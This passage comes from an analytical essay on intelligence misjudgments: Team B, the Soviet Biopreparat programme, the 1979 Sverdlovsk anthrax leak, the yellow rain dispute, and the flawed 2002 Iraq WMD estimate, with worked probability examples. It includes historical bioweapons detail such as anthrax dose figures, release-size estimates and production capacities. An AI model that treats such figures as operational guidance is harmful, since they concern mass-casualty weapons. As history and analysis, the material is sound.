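The Senate committee supported outside review and found that the two technical panels had contributed constructively. But it concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome of the panel on Soviet aims. It also criticised the agencies for sending relatively junior analysts to debate prestigious opponents, and deplored leaks that gave the press a garbled account. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate.

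Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the panel was meant to find out why earlier estimates had misled, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good defence of appointing critics, but choosing them for their disagreement makes their conclusion weak evidence of what the whole field would conclude from the same material. Wallop objected that the committee had judged the quality of the two sides' work without asking which side was right. He had a point, although in 1978 nobody could check a claim about Soviet intentions the way analysts had used Corona imagery to check the number of launchers.

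Pipes later argued that American scientists tended to treat whatever they could not observe and measure as if it did not exist. He thought they should have read Soviet military journals, which discussed how to win a nuclear war. These journals were evidence about doctrine that satellites could not have supplied. But officers in most countries write about winning, and a doctrine doesn't show that a government believes it could win or would take the risk. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that even a theoretical Soviet ability to destroy American missiles in a first strike probably could not have produced political gains, because the outcome was so uncertain and the remaining American forces so strong. By contrast, the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified still distort American assessments.

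The year after Team B, the CIA (1977) acknowledged in an estimate of Soviet aims that there was "very little hard evidence" on why Moscow wanted its strategic forces. It set out two general lines of argument and did not ask the agencies to choose between them. Readers could see why the experts disagreed, but a president deciding how many missiles to buy still had to act on one view.

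## Soviet biological weapons and yellow rain: a missed programme and a disputed accusation

In 1976, while Team B was arguing about a submarine detector that nobody had seen, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme. Four years earlier it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for war. Western governments suspected a violation by 1980, but they did not learn how big the programme was until one of its scientists defected in 1989. In the meantime, the United States accused Soviet allies of spraying villagers in South-East Asia with fungal poison, but the yellow material that refugees handed in as evidence turned out to be bee droppings.

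### A weapons programme inside civilian biology

Biopreparat was officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later inspections, described it as a cover for developing and producing biological weapons (Kelly 2002, in *The Trilateral Agreement*). Its scientists worked on one weapons programme targeting people, code-named Ferment, and another targeting crops and livestock. They used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or hardier, for example by making plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics.

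*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military laboratories in the Soviet programme and nearly 50 other institutes and factories that worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

The civilian cover worked well because much of it was true. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the programme to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership and knew that Soviet biology was far behind the West's. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". A secret decree of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat. Another decree, in 1974,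 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. An outsider who saw new laboratories and newly hired microbiologists therefore had a good innocent explanation for them.

The equipment was equally ambiguous because it was "dual-use", meaning that it had both peaceful and military purposes. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb, and a chamber that exposes animals to airborne germs can test either a vaccine or a weapon. The Corona satellites had settled the question of the missile gap because an ICBM complex is distinctive from above, but a satellite photograph could not show what was growing in tanks inside a building.

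President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but KGB officers kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that it continued in secret. In 1972 the Soviet health minister visited laboratories that the Americans were converting to cancer research, but he complained that the visit was superficial. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that the United States may itself have encouraged the Soviet mistake through a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that it had a clandestine programme.

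### The anthrax deaths of 1979

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. The news reached the West that October, when a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident with thousands of deaths. The CIA heard a lower figure of 40 to 60 from a Soviet emigrant, and at first found too little evidence to blame an illegal weapons store. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and noticed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site there. They also found that the Soviet defence minister had visited. The United States had collected this evidence months earlier, but nobody had known what to look for.

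By March 1980 a committee of the intelligence agencies saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active weapons programme at the site, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The committee noted that Moscow usually announced natural epidemics but had said nothing about this one. This argument from silence is better than most because the analysts compared the silence with normal Soviet behaviour. They also argued that so many deaths meant more germs than peaceful research would need. The State Department dissented. It accepted that weapons stocks had been involved but saw inadequate evidence that the site was still producing them.

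Moscow then said that people had eaten contaminated meat. This was plausible, since anthrax had infected livestock in the region since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that April. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, reviewed the American evidence for the CIA and was sceptical. The analysts thought that some victims had inhaled spores and others had later eaten infected beef, which would explain why the deaths continued for nearly two months. But the reports contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax, which made Meselson doubt the informants, most of whom were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk also told him that he had seen nothing unusual.

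In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and presented 96 cases of anthrax, 79 of them intestinal, with 64 deaths. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and the next year he told the Senate that the evidence supported it. He and his colleagues thought the Soviet case needed more evidence, so he kept asking to investigate in Sverdlovsk.

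The dead animals misled people because a cloud of spores drifting over the countryside would also kill sheep, so the deaths fitted both explanations. The Soviet government had also chosen which medical data the visiting doctors would present, so outside experts could check whether the account was consistent but could not tell what had been left out.

### Pasechnik, the inspections and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. Britain and the United States already had extensive intelligence on the Soviet programme, but by Kelly's account only Pasechnik's information was credible and detailed enough to get their leaders' attention. On 14 May 1990 the two countries' ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow.

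Soviet papers collected in Hoffman (2010), *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show how officials prepared for such questions. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information about Sverdlovsk with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every previous Soviet denial, and the foreign ministry backed down. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had instructions to tell the Americans, "We have no biological weapons."

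British and American inspectors visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations over the visits had given the staff time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

| Institute | What the inspectors found | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|
| Obolensk | Plague laboratories and chambers for testing airborne germs | Refused access to some areas, citing quarantine |
| Koltsovo | Research on smallpox | Technical staff admitted it, then senior officials contradicted them |
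| Leningrad | Sealed milling machines | Said they were for grinding salt |
| Leningrad | Chambers for explosive tests | Said they were for agricultural projects |

Each answer might have satisfied a visitor who knew nothing else, but the inspectors could challenge them because Pasechnik had worked in the Leningrad institute and knew the other institutes well. Still, the visits produced no "smoking gun". When Soviet inspectors toured old American weapons sites that December, they saw derelict filling lines and claimed that the United States was keeping a mothballed programme. Both sides could point to suspicious equipment, but only the British and Americans had a credible insider to explain it.

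A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, arrived in the United States in 1992. He had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and had a broader view of the organisation than Pasechnik. He had also taken part in the earlier visits as a member of the Soviet side, and he confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors. His account was therefore valuable as a second source and as a check on what the inspectors had seen.

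Insiders could still describe only the parts of the programme they knew. Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the armed forces planned to use the weapons. Under a September 1992 agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States, inspectors returned to Obolensk and visited three new civilian sites, where they found evidence of past weapons work, such as aerosol test chambers and large-scale production in hardened buildings. But Russia never let them into its military laboratories, and the inspections had ended by 1996. Pasechnik and Alibek could tell inspectors where to look and what to ask, much as an employee using a whistleblower channel could for an undisclosed AI model, but they could not get them access.

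In February 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, told President Bush that the American accusations were correct. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted "our military development was the cause". An admission that damages the speaker's own country is far stronger evidence than a denial. But Yeltsin gave no details, and the head of the committee he had set up to oversee disarmament soon expressed doubt about the military explanation.

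### The map and the wind

Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so he and his colleagues reconstructed the outbreak from other sources, including gravestones, interviews with relatives, notes that local pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies, and a list of 68 dead that the government had used to compensate families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 people who died and 11 who survived. The team had dropped three names from the government's list because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man.

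The investigators had home and work addresses for 66 of the 77 patients, and looked at where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere, bringing the total to 60 of 66. Infected meat would have spread through shops and family kitchens, so it would be very unlikely to cause cases grouped by workplace along a straight line leading to a military laboratory.

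The date of the release was inferred from five patients, army reservists who lived and worked outside the affected area but had attended daytime classes at Compound 32, the base next to Compound 19, starting on Monday 2 April. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did so again that month. Livestock had died in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after the release.

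The study also explained the long series of deaths that had misled the CIA's analysts. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, those who died most commonly fell ill nine or ten days later, but one victim fell ill only after 43 days. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks. The analysts had correctly identified the accident but added infected beef as a second cause to explain the delay, which inhaled spores alone could account for.

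In 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, still maintained that an outbreak caused by a single military release would have ended in two or three days, and that nobody on the base had fallen ill. But the incubation period of anthrax explains why cases could keep appearing for longer than that. His second claim conflicts with the compensation list, which includes five people who had lived in Compound 19.

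How much anthrax escaped is less certain. Meselson and his colleagues started from a workshop 2.8 kilometres from the compound, where about 2% of the workforce fell ill. A US defence estimate held that 8,000 spores would kill half the people who inhaled them. People differ in how susceptible they are, and in experiments on monkeys a tenfold change in dose moved the death rate by 0.7 standard deviations. A 2% death rate is about 2.05 standard deviations below the middle, so the dose would have been:

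$$8{,}000\times10^{-2.05/0.7}\approx9\ \text{spores}$$

Their model of the cloud implied that a worker there would inhale about one of every 440 million spores released. If each worker inhaled nine spores, the release was therefore about 4 billion spores, weighing a few milligrams. If instead everyone were equally susceptible, with half dying at the dose of 45,000 spores that other monkey experiments suggested, each worker would have inhaled about 1,300 spores and the release would have been nearly a gram.

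The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kilograms, at least 10,000 times Meselson's estimate. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures. The difference matters because the treaty allows small quantities for defensive research. In 1980 the agencies had inferred from the deaths that the release was large, and from its size that there was a weapons programme. They were right about the programme, but if Meselson's estimate is correct, this argument for it was wrong. A large factory can also have a small leak. Alibek said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and people involved in the programme later blamed the accident on maintenance workers who had failed to replace a filter.

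### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, said the United States had "physical evidence" of poison warfare in South-East Asia. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying its Vietnamese and Laotian allies with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by fungi. The alleged victims were mostly resistance fighters in Cambodia and Hmong villagers in Laos, many of whom had fought for the CIA during the Vietnam War. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) reports that by the end of 1981 refugees and resistance groups had described 384 attacks and about 7,500 deaths. Around 70% of the refugee accounts from Laos mentioned an oily yellow liquid that sounded like rain as it fell.

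Sharon Watson, a US Army toxicologist, first suggested a fungal poison in July 1981, when she noticed that the reported vomiting, blisters and bleeding resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, a group of mycotoxins. Laboratories then reported trichothecenes in leaves from the alleged attacks and in blood and urine from alleged victims. Haig said these poisons did not occur naturally in the region, but academic critics disagreed.

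According to *Cold War history*, a history article reposted on an internet forum, a US Army laboratory and government laboratories in France, Sweden and Canada could not repeat the findings and detected no mycotoxins in the samples. This is a weak source for an important point. The negative results could also be misleading, because soil microbes can destroy trichothecenes within days. Even so, a detection that only some laboratories can repeat is a poor basis for accusing a government of breaking two treaties.

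The yellow material was easier to identify. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, write that investigators in several countries examined at least 100 samples and found the same in every one. American officials replied that the attackers had added the pollen deliberately to carry the poison into the lungs. Watson called it a "very clever mixture". Like Team B's argument about an undetected submarine system, this theory treated an awkward observation as a sign of the enemy's skill.

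Closer study of the pollen in the yellow spots contradicted the accusation. Joan Nowicke of the Smithsonian Institution found that the pollen came from plant families common in South-East Asia, and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A factory-made weapon should have been much more uniform. The grains in one sample were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested the contents. Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, concluded that the spots were bee faeces.

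Nobody in the dispute knew whether Asian honeybees defecated in large enough numbers to look like rain. In March 1984 Meselson, Seeley and a Thai bee expert went to Thailand to find out. Near Chiang Mai they watched a swarm leave its nests and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more in a few minutes, flying so high that the bees were hard to see. An American government team observed similar showers the next month. Hmong refugees who said they had witnessed attacks identified bee droppings on leaves as the poison. In 1976 some villagers in eastern China had also mistaken bee droppings for spray from aircraft.

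### What defenders of the charge still argue

The bees explain the spots but not the reported deaths or the red, white or green smoke in some accounts. Meselson and Robinson attribute the casualties to disease, explosions, smoke from marker rockets, and riot-control gas, which armies were using in the area. Their explanation is plausible but hard to check decades later. Some doctors in the refugee camps thought local diseases could not account for the symptoms.

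In *Yellow Rain*, Katz and Singer (2022) emphasise that people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan described similar attacks and symptoms. Bees over Thailand can hardly explain reports from Afghanistan, where a Dutch journalist said he had filmed a Soviet helicopter dropping canisters and later developed blisters. The similarity would be strong evidence if the accounts were independent, but nearly all those from Laos came from two camps run by former Hmong army officers, and most of those from Cambodia came from the Khmer Rouge, who had strong reasons to accuse Vietnam. By 2001 the United States had apparently dropped its claims about mycotoxins in Afghanistan.

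Defenders of the accusation can also cite insiders. Haig's case included a Laotian pilot who defected and said he had taken part in chemical attacks, and other defectors described Soviet advisers handling chemical weapons. These witnesses show why defection alone does not make a source reliable, as the United States found again with Iraqi defectors before 2003. Inspectors tested Pasechnik's claims inside the buildings he described, but no Western observer saw any of the alleged attacks in South-East Asia. Much of the intelligence supporting the accusation reached the public only through leaks.

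The samples were almost certainly not a weapon, and the public evidence for fungal toxins is very weak. Laotian or Vietnamese forces may still have used some other chemical on some occasions. The American government did not withdraw the charge. According to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987), it repeated the charge in its 1987 report on Soviet treaty violations, three years after its own team had observed the bees.

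### Whether yellow rain damaged the case about Sverdlovsk

Meselson and Robinson warn that a badly run investigation "imperils the credibility of subsequent investigations", in a passage quoted in the Meselson Archive's *Yellow Rain*. This is an argument about how people should respond to a discredited accuser, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a careful agency's accusations are right 90% of the time and a careless agency's 50%, and an outsider thinks the agency is equally likely to be either. The outsider should expect its next accusation to be right 70% of the time. If one accusation then proves false, the chance that the agency is careful falls to 17%, and the expected accuracy of its next accusation falls to 57%. (The numbers are invented.)

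This is harder to show for Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton think the collapse of the yellow rain charge probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about the anthrax accusation. But those doubts began before Haig's speech, and Meselson had medical reasons for them. He publicly supported the meat story after the discovery about the bees, but also after the Soviet doctors' presentations, so the two influences are hard to separate.

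The American and British governments do not seem to have lost any confidence. US intelligence kept rejecting the Soviet explanation throughout the 1980s, and the two countries confronted Moscow about seven months after Pasechnik defected. If the yellow rain dispute damaged confidence, it probably did so among scientists and the public, who could not see the secret evidence and had to decide how far to trust the people who had seen it.

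There is better evidence that intelligence about Soviet biological weapons influenced the yellow rain accusation. Watson drew partly on classified intelligence about those weapons when she proposed that the mystery poison was a fungal toxin, and in about 1982 government lawyers assessed Sverdlovsk and yellow rain together as possible violations of the same treaty. The Soviet Union was breaking that treaty, which made it reasonable to investigate the refugees' reports but had no bearing on whether the yellow spots contained poison.

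## Iraq's weapons in 2002 and Syria's reactor in 2007

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action against Iraq, several senators asked the US intelligence agencies for an estimate of the country's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry, the agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate on the subject, and their last full joint assessment dated from December 2000. They finished the estimate within weeks, and nearly all of its main judgments were wrong. In 2007, American officials correctly judged that a plain-looking building in the Syrian desert contained a nuclear reactor, largely because they had photographs from inside it.

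### What the agencies concluded about Iraq

*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. US intelligence agencies had high confidence in the first judgment, moderate confidence in the second, and low confidence in their ability to predict when Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, would use such weapons. They also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes, which made it hard for them to treat a failure to find weapons as evidence that Iraq had none.

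American and allied forces invaded in March 2003. According to the CIA, military and intelligence teams then hunted separately for the same Iraqi scientists, so in May the US government created the Iraq Survey Group to run a single investigation. Its final report, the 2004 Duelfer Report, is named after the group's last leader, Charles Duelfer. Laurence Silberman, Charles Robb and the rest of the WMD Commission compared the estimate with the group's findings in their *Case Study*, part of a 2005 inquiry for President Bush.

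| Judgment in October 2002 | Main evidence | Dissent | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme | Orders for aluminium tubes | The State Department doubted it; the Energy Department agreed but thought the tubes were for rockets | The programme ended in 1991, and rockets best explain the tubes |
| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile factories | One informant, Curveball | None in the key judgments | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991–92 and had no mobile factories |
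| Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents and was making more | Satellite pictures of tanker trucks | None in the key judgments | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
| Iraq probably intended its drones to spread biological agents | The drones' capabilities and earlier Iraqi projects | The Air Force thought they were mainly for reconnaissance | Iraq wanted them for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
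| Iraq's missiles exceeded the UN limit of 150 km | Flight tests | None in the key judgments | Correct, though Iraq had kept none of its old Scud missiles |

In October 2002 the CIA released an unclassified version to the public, worded with more certainty than the secret text. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words, phrases and whole sentences that the CIA left out, including the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes.

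### The programme the agencies had missed

Before the first Gulf War, the agencies had made the opposite mistake and underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. After the war they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected.

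They had also underestimated its biological weapons. Before the war they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. In 1995 UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence of suspicious imports, and Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then admitted that it had made 30,165 litres, thirty times the American figure, and filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

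By 2002 analysts feared another surprise like the one in 1991. The earlier mistake was a good reason to assign a higher prior probability to Iraqi weapons and to put less weight on a lack of sightings. But it was not evidence of what a particular shipment of metal was for. As late as December 2000 the agencies had seen no firm evidence that Iraq was taking major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme. They had estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but didn't know whether it had started.

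### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples when a shipment was seized abroad. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form used in bombs. The Army's conventional weapons experts, at the National Ground Intelligence Center, strengthened this view by advising that the tubes were poor material for rockets.

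These experts had not looked up Iraq's rocket. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that its 81-millimetre Nasser rocket used the same alloy as the tubes, and the tubes matched the rocket's dimensions exactly, including wall thickness. The Energy Department, which employs the US government's main nuclear specialists, had circulated the measurements in August 2001. The Army's two rocket analysts told the WMD Commission they had never received them. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA declined, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

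All the agencies agreed that Iraq *could* make centrifuges from the tubes, and many analysts treated this as support for the CIA's view. They gave too little attention to how well the tubes suited rockets. To use invented percentages, an analyst might start with even odds between centrifuges and rockets. The chance that the tubes would exactly match Iraq's existing rocket might be 90% if Iraq wanted rockets, but only 5%, by coincidence, if it wanted centrifuges. The match then lowers the probability of centrifuges from 50% to 5%. An analyst who thinks Iraq might have copied the rocket's dimensions as a disguise could raise the chance of a match in the centrifuge case to 30%, but the probability of centrifuges would still be only 25%. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment work before 1991, later told investigators that the disguise would have been of little use, because Iraq had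 trouble importing anything.

The Energy Department had other technical objections. Iraq's best centrifuge before 1991 could do four to five times as much enrichment as one built from the tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make one bomb a year, but it was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever operated. The agencies treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of the purchase's importance, but an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a tube with looser specifications.

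The State Department's intelligence bureau relied on the Energy Department's analysis, but its dissent also noted the enormous quantity of tubes, the way Iraqis had tested them, and their unusual carelessness about keeping the purchase secret. The bureau considered artillery rockets the most likely use. It did not see a "compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear weapons programme, though it accepted that Saddam still wanted a bomb. The Senate committee later agreed with this dissent, according to OnTheIssues' *Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq* (2004). Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that the committee also concluded that the information available before the war pointed to rockets.

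The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, citing attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, the regrouping of scientists, and a report about uranium from Niger. Its representative later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the main conclusion, although he denied any political pressure. The WMD Commission found no evidence that such pressure had changed analysts' judgments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concluded that the sudden shift in the 2002 estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it. Analysts can also avoid unpopular conclusions without being pressured to do so.

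The Iraq Survey Group found some facts that still seemed to support the CIA's view of the tubes. Iraq had made earlier rockets from cheaper tubes, and just before the war it was accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories while still seeking precise ones abroad. The investigators concluded that engineers had tightened the specifications to improve accuracy, or to look busy to a demanding boss. Outsiders had taken the expensive precision as a sign of an important secret, but officials' fear explained much of it.

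### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The judgment about Iraq's biological weapons depended mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who was seeking asylum abroad. He was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which would not let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him about germ factories on trucks. It regarded itself as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether he was honest, but they could check only whether his story was plausible.

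American intelligence had warnings that Curveball might be unreliable. The foreign service had said he spoke no English, but an American who met him in May 2000 found that he spoke it very well and seemed to have a hangover. In 2001 two foreign services noticed in satellite pictures that a wall blocked the route his trucks supposedly took. American analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In April 2002 a second foreign service said that much of his account was probably true but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

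The estimate attributed its claim about mobile factories to multiple sources. Besides Curveball, these were three men who had each supplied a single report. One of them later withdrew his story. The Defense Department had already declared another a fabricator but never recalled his report, so analysts used it again. The effect on readers was much the same as that of circular reporting, although the men did not all repeat one source.

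Curveball's 100 reports were also only slightly stronger evidence than a few would have been. If, for illustration, analysts would give a claim a 20% chance of being true without an informant's reports, and think there is a 30% chance that he is inventing everything, his reports can raise the claim's probability to at most 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 76%. More reports from him can raise that limit only if they also make him more believable.

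In December 2002 a CIA operations officer argued at a meeting that nobody had properly checked Curveball. A biological weapons analyst defended him because his account was detailed and technically sound, and her view prevailed. Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 without hearing of the doubts. A senior officer later said he had warned the CIA's two top officials, but neither remembered being warned.

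After the war, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret project began. Travel records showed he had been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers. The two suspicious trailers that soldiers found in Iraq were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. They thought he had lied to get asylum.

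### The tanker trucks

Satellite analysts had associated a distinctive tanker truck with Iraq's chemical weapons in the 1980s. In the spring of 2002 they began to see many of these trucks at ammunition depots. They inferred that the trucks were supporting chemical weapons, then that Iraq had already distributed these weapons to its forces, and then that it must have restarted production. The agencies stated this conclusion with high confidence. If each of the three inferences had an 80% chance of being right given the one before, the conclusion would have had a 51% chance.

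Part of the apparent increase in trucks may have come from more frequent satellite photography. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but the weapons analysts did not know how much it had grown. If a truck visits a depot one day in five, 50 pictures taken on different days will show it about 10 times and 120 pictures about 24 times, even though nothing at the depot has changed. Analysts should have compared the share of pictures that showed trucks, and only at depots that satellites had regularly photographed before the increase. An agency that starts watching a foreign AI laboratory more closely can make the same mistake, because it will see more hiring and more deliveries even if the laboratory's activity has not changed.

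Curveball also influenced this judgment, although he had said little about chemical weapons. One senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little chemical capability, until the reports of mobile germ factories reversed that shift. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. The two high-confidence judgments therefore relied partly on the same source.

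### How concealment became proof

The agencies knew that Iraq had deceived inspectors in the past, and they used this to explain away almost any evidence that contradicted their conclusions. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a probable cover story. Inspectors searched for years without finding mobile factories, and in a memorandum the CIA treated this as a sign that the factories were "well hidden". Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss them as part of the deception.

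The CIA repeated Team B's mistake about the Soviet submarine detector when it treated Iraq's denial that the tubes were for centrifuges as further evidence of guilt. The CIA would have counted an admission as proof, so a denial had to count at least slightly against centrifuges, though it should have counted very little given Iraq's record of lying.

Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was more reasonable evidence, because governments with nothing to hide usually have less reason to obstruct. Suppose the prior probability of hidden weapons was 50%, and a government with weapons would obstruct 95% of the time. If an analyst assumes a government without weapons would obstruct only 10% of the time, the probability rises to 90%. If a government like Saddam's would obstruct 60% of the time even without weapons, the probability should rise only to 61%. The agencies had no way to measure how often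 such a government would obstruct, but the WMD Commission found that in twelve years they had not written a single analysis of whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons.

In its review *Misreading Intentions* (2006), which the National Security Archive published, the CIA faulted its analysts for not considering how events would look to "a paranoid dictatorship". TIME summarised the CIA's explanation as follows: Saddam used to lie about his weapons, so the agency believed he was still lying.

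### Why Iraq acted as if it had weapons

After the first Gulf War, the UN would lift economic sanctions on Iraq only if it disarmed. Saddam at first expected weak inspections and declared only some of his weapons. When the inspectors proved thorough, he feared they would find the rest, so in the summer of 1991 he had Hussein Kamil secretly destroy large quantities of them. Iraq kept poor records of the destruction and later could not prove that the weapons were gone.

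Saddam also wanted his enemies to remain unsure whether he had chemical weapons. He believed that these weapons had saved Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s and had helped deter the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he thought it too dangerous to make clear, especially to Iran, that he no longer had them. He therefore tried to cooperate enough to end the sanctions without looking weak. One informant had given nearly the same explanation before the war, saying that for Iraq to admit it had no such weapons would be tantamount to suicide in the Middle East.

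Greater honesty did not help Iraq much either. When it released a large cache of hidden documents after Kamil's defection in 1995, inspectors concluded that it had probably been hiding even more. As evidence of obstruction, Powell played the Security Council an intercepted order to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared, weeks before the invasion. A later military study, described in Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, found that Powell and the agencies had misunderstood the order, which was issued while Iraq was trying to cooperate.

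Only a handful of people knew that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Saddam's generals were surprised when he told them so in late 2002, and some still believed in a hidden reserve when the war began. An American spy among them might therefore have sincerely but wrongly reported that the weapons existed. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* adds that Saddam misjudged American intentions partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. He may have assumed that Washington already knew he was bluffing.

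### Inspections from November 2002 to March 2003

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, after four years away, and stayed until just before the invasion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), led by Mohamed ElBaradei, handled nuclear questions. A separate team under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

The IAEA could test two of the agencies' claims directly. It examined the tubes and concluded that they were probably for rockets. It also obtained documents that supposedly showed that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium ore concentrate, and quickly recognized them as forgeries. They had false signatures and an out-of-date legal reference, and one mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Officers at the American embassy in Rome had received the same documents in October. The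 State Department's analysts doubted them, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. Meanwhile, President Bush told Congress in January that, according to the British government, Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

Blix's inspectors found some empty chemical warheads and required Iraq to destroy missiles that exceeded the range limit. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of banned mobile or underground factories. He did not say that Iraq had disarmed, because it still could not account for many of its old weapons.

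These findings hardly changed the American estimate. In January 2003 the agencies repeated that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents, and in February the CIA listed 21 biological agents that Iraq could use. But the agencies became less certain about Iraq's attempt to buy American mapping software, which in October 2002 they had taken as a sign that Iraq might use drones against the United States. By March the CIA considered this an open question, because the purchase might have been inadvertent.

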